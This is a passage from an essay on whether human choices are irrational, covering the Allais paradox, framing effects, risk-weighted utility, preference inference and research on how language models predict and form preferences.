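u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) + 0.89u(1).

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

If she also prefers the ten tickets to the eleven, she must have

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0).

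Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1),

which contradicts the earlier result. It makes no difference how much or how little she values each sum.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried a version with much smaller imaginary prizes in *Prospect Theory* (1979). Of the 72 people they asked, 82% took the sure prize in the first choice and 83% took the riskier option in the second. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated this and other questions from the paper with about 4,000 people in 19 countries and found most of the original patterns, though often weaker. But Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022) and call the Allais pattern fragile. It is likely to appear when the prizes are large and imaginary, and it tends to reverse under some other conditions.

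Even the statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of the axioms, made the Allais choices. His own version of expected utility theory had a rule much like independence. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that he broke his own theory when he first met the problem, then set out the prizes ticket by ticket, as in the table above, and persuaded himself that he had made an error. The table changes many people's minds too, but others still want the sure million.

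### Framing and preference reversals

Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem (1981) seems harder to excuse. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose to save 200 for certain. The other group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a programme with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Here, 78% chose the gamble. Both groups had the same options, because if 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die.

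Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* with 36 samples and more than 6,000 people. They found the same effect, at about half its original size. The wording changed many people's answers, so at least some of them would presumably have chosen differently if they had seen the other version. Because each person saw only one version, the experiment can't show which individuals were inconsistent.

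The students may also have understood the options differently. David Mandel (2014) found that most people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes that programme better than one that saves exactly 200. When he wrote "exactly 200", the effect disappeared. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) also made the wording exact and still found the effect, so misunderstanding is probably not the whole explanation.

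Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) found another kind of inconsistency by asking people to choose between two bets and to say what price they would sell each one for if they owned it. In a typical pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot had a one-third chance of winning $16 and a two-thirds chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safe bet but asked a higher price for the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students did this every time they had chosen the safe bet.

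Suppose one of them would sell the safe bet for $3.50 and the long shot for $5. If she priced them honestly, she likes the long shot as much as $5 and the safe bet as much as $3.50. She prefers $5 to $3.50, so by transitivity she should prefer the long shot, but she chose the safe bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) suspected the psychologists' experiments were flawed, so they ran their own with real payments. They tried to rule out other explanations, but the reversals persisted.

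Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) later traced only about a tenth of the reversals to circular preferences. More often, people overpriced the long shot, probably because being asked for a sum of money drew their attention to the $16 prize. If so, many of these people had no fixed preference that both questions measured.

People are somewhat inconsistent even when nobody changes the question. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019) had 33 people choose 108 times, always in the same format, among lotteries with an even chance of winning either of two amounts, such as 11 or 72 tokens. Under the rule they tested, roughly, someone who chooses one lottery over a second, and the second over a third, shouldn't then choose the third when the first would have cost her less.

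All 33 people broke this rule at least once. The median number of violations was 59, compared with about 4,570 for computer simulations that chose at random, so most people were far from perfect but much more consistent than chance. The most serious violations went with more activity in brain regions that track how much a person values an option, and the researchers suggest that random variation in those regions makes people value the same thing slightly differently from one moment to the next. (Earlier studies had found that patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex break such rules more often.)

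### When two outcomes are the same

The case against the Allais choices assumes that winning nothing is the same outcome in both choices. Someone who draws ticket 11 after choosing the gamble has turned down a certain million, and she may regret it. If she draws it after choosing the ten tickets, she was likely to win nothing anyway. Several decision theorists therefore treat "nothing, after refusing a sure million" and plain "nothing" as different outcomes. The two can then have different utilities, so the contradiction in the algebra disappears and the choices break no rule. Paul Weirich thinks the difference doesn't depend on feelings, because the value of a sum of money may depend partly on the risks a person ran to get it.

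This defence works only if the person's regret would be strong enough. Suppose that, regret aside, winning nothing has a utility of 0 for her, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 2. The sure million beats the gamble only if winning nothing after refusing it has a utility below −9, so her regret would have to be more than nine times as bad as $1 million is good. Few people would say their regret would be that bad. But if $5 million has a utility of only 1.2 for her, the regret only has to bring the utility of winning nothing below −1, and some people may well feel that strongly.

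A bigger problem is that the same move can excuse any choices. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses in detail Broome's well-known example of a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and he would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, yet they seem sensible enough. We can remove the circle by distinguishing "home, without being a coward" from "home, as a coward". Maurice ranks the first above Rome and the second below mountaineering.

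Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor who cares only about his returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has strong feelings about particular pairings. If Maurice may distinguish two ways of staying at home, Herb can distinguish "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" from "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", and his preferences no longer form a circle either. Anyone else can do the same, including the academic with her three contracts. If people may divide outcomes however they like, nobody can break the transitivity rule.

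Broome concluded that the rule has content only if some differences don't count. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice can plausibly make an outcome worse, so Maurice may count it. But having Volkswagen as the alternative doesn't make Fiat shares worse for someone who cares only about returns. Herb should therefore be indifferent between his two versions of Fiat, so his preferences are inconsistent after all. Gustafsson adopts a similar principle, because without one the academic could refuse to pay the dean by saying that she prefers "contract A and a dollar less" to B, but prefers B to "contract A and a dollar less, when I could have kept A for nothing".

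Broome's principle works only if we can say which differences a person may rationally care about, and that requires judging what is worth caring about. To call Herb inconsistent, we have to say that he shouldn't prefer one of his two versions of Fiat to the other. That criticises a single preference, which a moderate Humean hoped to avoid by criticising only combinations of preferences, and logic alone can't justify it. A purely logical agent could establish that no utilities fit the Allais choices as the table describes them, but it couldn't tell whether something that mattered was missing from the table.

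Filipović doubts that the principle can be applied reliably. In his variation on the story, Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly after refusing to climb one. Whether feeling silly justifies treating staying at home as a different outcome depends on whether it makes the outcome worse. That seems to depend on whether Maurice is right to care about it, which is what we were trying to find out. Filipović suggests that we stop dividing outcomes so finely and accept that transitivity is required only in some areas of life, perhaps in Herb's investments but not in Maurice's holidays. Somebody would still have to decide which areas those are, and it is hard to see how they could do so without considering what matters in each.

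Some of these judgements are easy. Hardly anyone thinks it matters whether an official describes a programme as saving 200 people or letting 400 die, if the same people live either way. This is why changing one's choice with the wording of the disease problem looks like a clear mistake, while the Allais choices remain controversial. But even this judgement depends on the view that people's lives matter here and the wording doesn't.

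### Caring about the worst case

Lara Buchak defends the Allais choices without redescribing any outcome. She thinks expected utility theory leaves out how people feel about risk itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two coffee drinkers who would both take one cup for certain over an even chance of two cups or none. One can't tolerate more than one cup, while the other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first but doesn't want to risk having none. Expected utility theory has to describe both as valuing the second cup less than the first, which is false of the drinker who would enjoy them equally.

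In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak adds a function r that measures how much weight a person gives to benefits she might not get. To value a lottery, she starts with the utility of its worst outcome. For each better outcome, she adds the improvement over the one below it, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

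Here x₁ is the worst outcome, and P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or something better. If r(p) is just p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so that a 50% chance of some benefit gets only a quarter of the weight of a certain one. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the Allais options come out like this:

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² |
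|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| Eleven tickets | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| Ten tickets | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

Someone who maximises expected utility would pick the gamble and the ten tickets. The cautious person picks the sure million and the ten tickets, as many people do, and can justify this without appealing to regret.

Buchak's theory has a drawback when people can learn something before they choose. Suppose that, in the first Allais choice, someone offers to tell the cautious person whether her ticket is above 11 before she decides. If it is, she gets $1 million whatever she does. If it isn't, she has to choose between a certain million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. The second option is now worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she would take the risk. But before she hears anything, a plan to take the risk if her ticket is 11 or lower is the same as the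 original gamble, which she likes less than the sure million. So she would rather not hear the information, even though it is free, and might pay a little to avoid hearing it.

She could avoid this by deciding in advance to take the million and sticking to her decision. Gustafsson rejects that solution because he thinks a rational person considers only the options still open to her. Buchak accepts that her theory has some drawbacks but still holds that people who weigh risk in this way are rational. Expected utility theory also has strange consequences. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if someone follows it and would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 however rich she was, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all.

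The weight a person gives to the worst case seems to be as much a part of her values as her liking for coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a question of fairness among her possible future selves, about how much the lucky ones should gain at the expense of the unlucky ones. A bold person and a cautious person can answer differently without either misunderstanding the odds.

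### Options a person can't rank

Completeness requires people to rank every pair of options, and many people can't. Suppose a young man is choosing between the army and the priesthood and doesn't prefer either. If he were indifferent, a slightly higher army salary would settle the matter. But he finds the choice just as hard with the higher salary, so he isn't indifferent.

Some philosophers think that one career really is better by his own standards, or that the two are exactly equal, and that he just can't tell which. Others think that it is vague which is better, or that the careers can't be compared at all. Ruth Chang thinks that they can be compared, but that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that we can give up completeness and keep much of the mathematics. In effect, we replace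 the young man's single utility function with a set of them, and he prefers one option to another only when every function in the set gives it a higher value.

Gustafsson argues that gaps like this also leave people open to exploitation. Suppose someone can't rank an apple against an orange, and a few cents wouldn't change that. She has the apple and swaps it for the orange, which she is free to do because she doesn't prefer either. Then she pays a few cents to swap the orange back for the apple, which she is also free to do. She now has the apple she started with and less money.

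She isn't forced to make either swap, though, and Gustafsson accepts that a careful person would refuse the first. He builds a longer series of offers in which even a careful person has to pay, but it relies on more assumptions, including that she ignores what she has already given up. People who can't rank two options may reasonably remember which one they started with. If she remembers, she can refuse to buy back the apple for more than it cost her to give it up, and the dealer makes nothing.

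The young man could also complete his preferences later without giving up any he has now. This isn't true of the self-torturer, an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. The self-torturer wears a machine with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each setting gives a slightly stronger shock than the last, but he can't feel the difference between adjacent settings. He gets $10,000 each time he turns the dial up one setting, and he can never turn it down. Each step seems worth taking, but at 1,000 he would have $10 million and be in such agony that he would give it all back to return to 0. His preferences form a circle, and he can satisfy transitivity only by changing one of them. Perhaps he should refuse some step, but it isn't obvious which, since every step looks as good as the one before.

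### Desires that conflict

People often want things they can't have together, and this is easy to mistake for inconsistency. A man may want to finish his novel tonight and also want to be fresh for work at seven. In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams compared such conflicts with conflicts between beliefs. Suppose the same man believes both that his train leaves at 7.10 and that it leaves on the hour. Once he notices that these can't both be true, he has a reason to doubt at least one, and his confidence will usually weaken. But noticing that he can't both finish the novel and get enough sleep gives him no reason to think either desire is mistaken, and he may still want both as much as before.

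Williams also pointed out that a desire can survive a decision against it, often as regret. If the man goes to bed, he may still wish that he had finished the novel, even if he doesn't think he decided wrongly. But if he checks the timetable and finds that the train leaves at 7.10, his belief that it leaves on the hour disappears entirely.

Williams thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. In Greek legend, Agamemnon kills his daughter Iphigenia so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Even if he was right that he had to do it, he would have good reason to be tormented afterwards, because his duty to his daughter was real. Someone who treated the two duties as contradictory beliefs would expect him to discard one and feel fine.

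Conflicting desires don't violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms either. The axioms apply to a person's preferences between whole options, after he has weighed everything he wants. The man with the novel can consistently prefer sleeping to reading, and reading to watching television, while wanting to do all three.

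## Whether a logical observer would judge people illogical

In "The Galileo Seven", a 1967 *Star Trek* episode, Spock commands a shuttle that has crash-landed on a planet with hostile inhabitants. He shows the inhabitants how powerful his weapons are, expecting them to run away. When they attack instead, he calls this a "most illogical reaction". Julia Galef uses the scene in her talk *The Straw Vulcan*, which *Communicating rationality to the public* transcribes. She took the title from the website TV Tropes, where a straw Vulcan is a supposedly rational character whose rationality is a caricature.

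Galef thinks Spock was irrational. She uses "rationality" to include forming accurate beliefs and choosing effective means to one's goals. Spock had repeatedly seen that other people do not behave as he would, but he ignored this evidence when predicting what the aliens would do. *Why Spock is Not Rational*, a book chapter based on the talk, adds that it is not logical to expect illogical beings to act logically. The ship's doctor tells Spock that anyone with feeling could have predicted the attack. Feeling may well help, but Spock could have predicted anger without sharing it, as a vet can predict that a cornered dog will bite.

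The aliens may not have been illogical. Attacking was a poor choice if they wanted above all to survive and believed they would lose a fight. But they may have wanted to drive the intruders out even if they died doing it, or believed the intruders would kill them anyway. Spock assumed he knew their goals and beliefs, and he had to be right about both to call them illogical.

### Five explanations of one woman

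An observer cannot discover people's goals just by watching them, for however long, without making further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by observing them. They describe a person as a combination of goals and a planner, which turns the goals into actions. The planner includes all the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias.

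Suppose that Nina takes her umbrella on wet mornings and leaves it at home on dry ones. On wet mornings when she is late for work, she also leaves it at home. Here are five accounts of her:

| Account | What she wants | How she chooses | Her mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | An umbrella when it rains and none when it's dry | Picks the best option, but forgets the umbrella when late | The late, wet mornings |
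| Perfect | An umbrella only when it rains and she has time | Always picks the best option | None |
| Perfectly bad | The opposite of what the perfect Nina wants | Always picks the worst option | Every morning |
| Reversed | An umbrella when it's dry and none when it rains | Picks the worst option, but forgets the umbrella when late | Every morning except the late, wet ones |
| Empty | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule | None |

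All five accounts fit everything Nina does, so watching her for another year would not help the observer choose between them, although most people would choose the first. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict what a person will do in every situation. Even then, it can't tell which of the person's actions are mistakes.

The same trick works for anyone. Call her goals R, her planner p and the resulting behaviour p(R). Now define a reversed planner, −p, which does with any set of goals what p would do with the opposite set, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If we give the reversed planner the opposite goals, the two reversals cancel out:

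−p(−R) = p(R)

A competent person who wants to be happy and a hopelessly incompetent one who wants to be miserable can therefore behave identically.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Reversing an account barely lengthens the program, because it adds only two minus signs. The program for the perfect account is also short, because it only needs to reproduce the person's behaviour and label whatever she did as what she wanted. Every account has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than this.

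A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it also has to include where and by how much her behaviour falls short of her goals. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for various goods. A full account would have to specify the size of this effect for each person and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument only as a conjecture. But even if they are wrong, we still can't use simplicity to distinguish the realistic account from its reversal.

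Asking Nina wouldn't tell the observer which of the five Ninas she is, because speaking is behaviour too, and all five would say that they forgot their umbrella. To believe her, the observer has to assume that people are usually good at saying what they want, which is very plausible but not established by her behaviour. Examining her brain would give the observer more evidence, since the theorem only covers behaviour, but the observer would still have to decide which brain processes count as wanting something.

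Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". They call the missing premises normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they presumably share many of these assumptions, but a purely logical agent would start without any.

### The principle of charity

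The American philosopher Donald Davidson proposed an assumption of this kind in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). He asked how someone could learn a stranger's language with no dictionary or translator. If the stranger says the same words whenever it rains, those words probably mean that it is raining. This inference assumes that the stranger can see the rain and is saying what he believes. Davidson held that the learner has to assume that most of the stranger's beliefs are true and consistent with one another. Philosophers call this the principle of charity.

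Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpretation that implies a stranger is wrong about nearly everything is most likely wrong itself, so he did not think of the principle as kindness. It also covers what people want, which rules out the perfectly bad Nina and probably the reversed one, who gets what she wants only on wet mornings when she is late. By the same reasoning, an observer that found human beings illogical all the time should suspect that it had misunderstood them.

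However, charity can be too generous. Taken to its limit, it favours the perfect Nina, who never forgets anything. Richard Grandy made a similar objection in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). He imagined a man called Paul who arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. Paul can see a man who is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only person drinking a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden and Paul has never seen him. An interpreter following charity would take Paul to be saying something true about the man in the garden, but Paul has far more likely made a natural mistake about the man in front of him. Grandy therefore proposed that interpreters should attribute whatever beliefs and desires make the other person's thinking most like their own, including its mistakes.

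This gives the right answer about Nina, because most people know what it is like to forget something in a hurry. Stephen Stich went further in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), arguing that people can make sense of one another because they think alike, whether or not they think well. If so, people could understand one another without being rational, and they could share some serious errors that they rarely notice.

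An observer unlike us might notice them, but it would also know less about what we were trying to do. A machine that had never been in a hurry would have to learn about hurrying by studying people, and it would again need some assumption about which of their actions were mistakes.

### Good use of a limited mind

Some apparent mistakes may be sensible ways of saving effort. The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people rely on short cuts because they cannot do all the calculations that economic theory requires, an idea known as bounded rationality. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed it in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), where they judge a way of thinking by weighing the quality of the decisions it leads to against the time and mental effort it takes.

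Galef gives an everyday example of this. It makes sense to pay an extra dollar for a much better sandwich, but not an extra $300 for a slightly better one, and the same reasoning applies to the time and effort spent gathering information. She quotes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's story of a man who spends years calculating which woman to marry, then finds that she has married someone else. Gigerenzer told the story to mock rational choice, but Galef answers that a rational man would have taken the delay into account.

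Lieder and Griffiths explain anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a starting number, in the same way. Someone guessing the temperature at which water boils on the summit of Everest might start from 100°C, knowing that the answer is lower, and adjust downwards in small steps. Each step takes time and improves her guess by less than the one before, so at some point it is reasonable to stop. She may stop at 85°C, although the answer is about 70°C. With two colleagues, Lieder and Griffiths tested this explanation by varying the penalties for being slow and for being wrong. As they predicted, people adjusted less when the penalty for slowness was higher and more when the penalty for error was higher.

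Such tests are important because the theory would otherwise be too easy to defend. A theorist who can decide how much effort thinking takes after seeing what people do can make any behaviour look like an efficient use of effort, much as dividing outcomes finely enough can make any preferences transitive. The social security numbers are also harder to explain than the Everest guess, because the boiling point at sea level is a sensible place to start, but nobody thinks a social security number has anything to do with the price of wine.

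Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a more ambitious version, in which a bias counts as rational if it would have served people well in their ancestors' environment. They think this would be extremely difficult to work out in practice. It also assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they point out is certainly false. A man who overeats at every party may be following a rule that helped his ancestors survive famines, but if he wants to lose weight, the rule still works against his goal.

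### How language models predict people

Actual AI systems are not purely logical agents, but researchers have tested whether they make Spock's mistake. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five language models from 2024 to predict people's choices between gambles. They used nearly 10,000 problems, each of which at least 15 people had already answered. A typical problem might be a choice between a certain $5 and an even chance of $10.

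When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they usually predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value (its average payout in dollars). GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule and about 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions about people had been.

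"Rational" here means only choosing the option with the higher average payout. Someone who prefers a certain $5 to an even chance of $11 turns down the higher average payout, but she doesn't break any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because an extra dollar may be worth less to her than the ones she already has. So the experiment shows that the models predicted people badly, but not how often people were irrational.

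Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse task, inferring what people want from what they choose. They adapted an earlier experiment in which people ranked 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Taking that sweet over two others, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is available. People's rankings agreed almost perfectly with a mathematical model that treats the chooser as rational. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for electric shocks.

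So people also interpret one another as more rational than they are, much as Davidson recommends. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this tendency from books and articles whose editors had removed the mistakes. They did not ask people to predict choices in the same gambles, so their study doesn't show whether the models did worse than people would have. But an earlier study found that people underestimate both how cautious and how reckless others are.

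Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, found something similar in a game where each player picks a number from 0 to 100. The winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two thirds. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50, so a player should choose 33. But if everyone works this out, she should choose 22, and if they all take the next step too, she should go lower still. Players who carried this reasoning all the way would choose 0 (or possibly 1, if only whole numbers are allowed).

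People rarely go that far. In a classic experiment with students, the average guess was 36.73. Alekseenko and colleagues described the same game and the same kind of opponents to five models from 2024 and 2025, whose average guesses ranged from 2.80 for Llama 4 Maverick to 22.24 for GPT-4o mini. An HSE University press release, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, says that the models often play "too smart" and lose. That seems right for Llama, but less so for GPT-4o mini. The target, two thirds of 36.73, was about 24, so a guess of 22 would have been very good against those students.

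The models adjusted their guesses to their opponents. Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 8.48 on average when the prompt described people who had done well on a test of careful thinking, and 27.88 when it described people who had done badly. It averaged 25.38 against angry opponents and 9.80 against opponents who were neither angry nor sad, so, unlike Spock, it didn't treat angry people as calm reasoners. However, the prompt also told each model that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, so a model might have been playing the part of an angry person rather than predicting what one would do.

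### How consistent the models are

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve AI models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, questions that psychologists had used to study human biases. Ten questions were about beliefs, such as probability judgments, and had correct answers. Larger and newer models did better on these. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, its smaller relative Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two.

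On six other questions, which were about preferences, the larger and newer models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six, while the older Claude 2 did so for only one. Bini and colleagues suspect this is partly because developers train the models on human ratings of their answers. Telling a model to behave like a rational investor made its answers only modestly more rational.

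Bini and colleagues call the human-like answers irrational because they violate expected utility theory. Some other tests use more debatable standards. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, report that larger models are generally more rational. But part of their test measures rationality by how often a model betrays its partner in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Someone who cooperates because she wants her partner to do well would score lower, even though she has made no mistake.

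*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists a comparison in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of such games and people in 37%. Teo theorizes that models reproduce the textbook answer to familiar games while people depart from it. But the textbook answer here is to betray, so this result goes against the theory. Teo took most of the listed results from the abstracts of other papers, so the list is weak evidence either way.

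#### Do models have one set of preferences?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) claims that value systems emerge in language models as the models grow. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then looked for circular preferences, in which a model prefers one event to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. If a model chose at random, about a quarter of all sets of three events would form a circle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. A single scale of utility, with some random variation, also fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models'.

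Forcing a model to choose may create preferences that it doesn't otherwise express. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports results for 24 models that could also answer that they had no preference or that it depended. Individual models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time when asked directly about their preferences.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reject the assumption that each model ranks its options on a single scale. If it did, and its inconsistencies were just random variation, a model that usually chose A over B and B over C would choose A over C at least as reliably. They tested seven models and found more violations of this rule than chance would explain in nearly every case. In a question about whom a runaway car should kill, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male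 executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it usually sacrificed the old woman rather than the athlete.

They suggest that such a model has several consistent rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. Similarly, a group of voters can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even if each voter is consistent. Their mathematical version of this idea often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. But some models also seemed to have several rankings of American cities by population, which has nothing to do with values, so the different rankings might reflect different ways of guessing rather than different ideas of what is good. The models were also fairly small, so the result doesn't rule out Mazeika and colleagues' finding that the largest models are more consistent.

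Even a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that each of seven models ranked outcomes consistently. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Other language models judged the texts without knowing the promised outcome. Texts written for a high-ranked outcome beat texts written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better text 76.8% of the time. It would be surprising if caring about a cause made no difference to people's work, even though they are often lazy about causes they say they support.

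The models also have trouble keeping track of someone else's preferences. If a woman would pay $30 for one lamp and $20 for another, she should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate amounts like these on a person's behalf and concluded that no single set of utilities describes the answers faithfully. An observer like this might call a person inconsistent because its own estimates of that person's preferences were inconsistent.

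### What a careful observer could still fault

People are still open to criticism. Galef mentions a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people, including, she says, half of a class at Princeton, answer that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. To see that the students are wrong, an observer needs to know only that they were trying to answer the question. It might still forgive them for not checking if they had more important things to do.

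People also hold beliefs that fit their own evidence badly. A builder who has finished his last ten jobs late may sincerely promise to finish the next one on time. He is ignoring his own record, although he isn't contradicting himself, because the eleventh job could be different. An observer could point out the poor fit with the evidence whatever the builder wanted, as Galef did with Spock's prediction about the aliens.

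Judging preferences illogical takes more care. Bini and colleagues describe a pair of questions that Kahneman and Tversky used. In the first, people imagine receiving $1,000, then choose between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of a further $1,000. Most take the $500. In the second, they imagine receiving $2,000, then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most take the gamble. Both questions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

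Someone who gives both of these answers is inconsistent if she cares only about how much money she ends up with, but she may not be if she also minds losing money she has already received. The observer could show her the final amounts and ask whether she wants to change either answer. Many people would probably change one, and they would then be correcting themselves by their own standard. This test isn't perfect, because people sometimes change their minds just because someone has argued with them. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments about the Allais choices, some changed their view of which answer was rational.

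The observer would find no similar mistake to point out to a mother who runs into a burning house, if she has the facts right and still thinks a small chance of saving her child is worth her life.

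## Whether an agent can have goals without emotion

Designers could give a purely logical agent a goal, but philosophers disagree about whether an agent that feels nothing would really want what it pursues. Hume's followers can say that it would, since they accept that some desires are too calm for anyone to notice. Other philosophers think that wanting something involves being able to feel pleased about it, so an agent incapable of pleasure could pursue a goal without wanting it.

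### Three accounts of desire

The most widely held account of desire, the action-based account, treats a desire as a disposition to act. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, quotes a precise version from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Stalnaker similarly defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. The condition about beliefs allows for mistakes. Someone who wants a gin and tonic may mix petrol with tonic because they think the petrol is gin.

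Smithies rejects this account and defends a version of the rival account, which is based on pleasure. He thinks that anyone who wants something for its own sake is disposed to feel pleased when she imagines having it. This doesn't imply that people are selfish. A father who wants his daughter to be well feels pleased at the thought of her being well, but he looks after her for her sake, not for the feeling. The pleasure need not be a bodily sensation. A motorcyclist whose anaesthetic has numbed all his senses can still be pleased that he survived his crash.

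A third account ties desire to the judgement that something is good. Warren Quinn held a related view, that a person's desires give her reasons to act only if she thinks they direct her towards something good. Smithies objects that young children and animals act sensibly on their desires without judging anything to be good. He also mentions Huckleberry Finn, who seems to want Jim to be free and helps him escape from slavery, although Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in.

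These accounts give different answers about simple machines. A thermostat set to 20°C turns the boiler on whenever the room is colder than that. If someone holds a candle under it, it turns the boiler off, which would be the right response if the room were warm. So it fits Stalnaker's definition surprisingly well. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said in 1979 that thermostats have beliefs. Anyone who finds this absurd can define goals in a way that requires more flexible behaviour. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps sending the same signal, whereas a cold person might light a fire, put on a jumper or visit a neighbour.

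A chess program is flexible in this way, at least on the board. If its opponent blocks one attack, it looks for another. The action-based account therefore implies that it wants to win, while the pleasure-based account implies that it wants nothing, because it isn't disposed to feel anything. The program scores each position only by estimating how likely it is to lead to a win. This is a little like judging the position to be good, but nothing in the program judges that winning is good.

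Suppose Ruth has promised to drive a colleague to the airport at five in the morning. She gets up and drives him, but feels no warmth towards him and no satisfaction afterwards. In Stalnaker's sense, she wanted to drive him, and she judged that it was good to keep her promise. On Smithies's account, whether she wanted to drive him depends on what she would have felt in other circumstances. If the thought of leaving him stranded would have upset her, she had a relevant desire even though she felt nothing that morning. If nothing about the promise could ever please or upset her, she kept it without wanting to.

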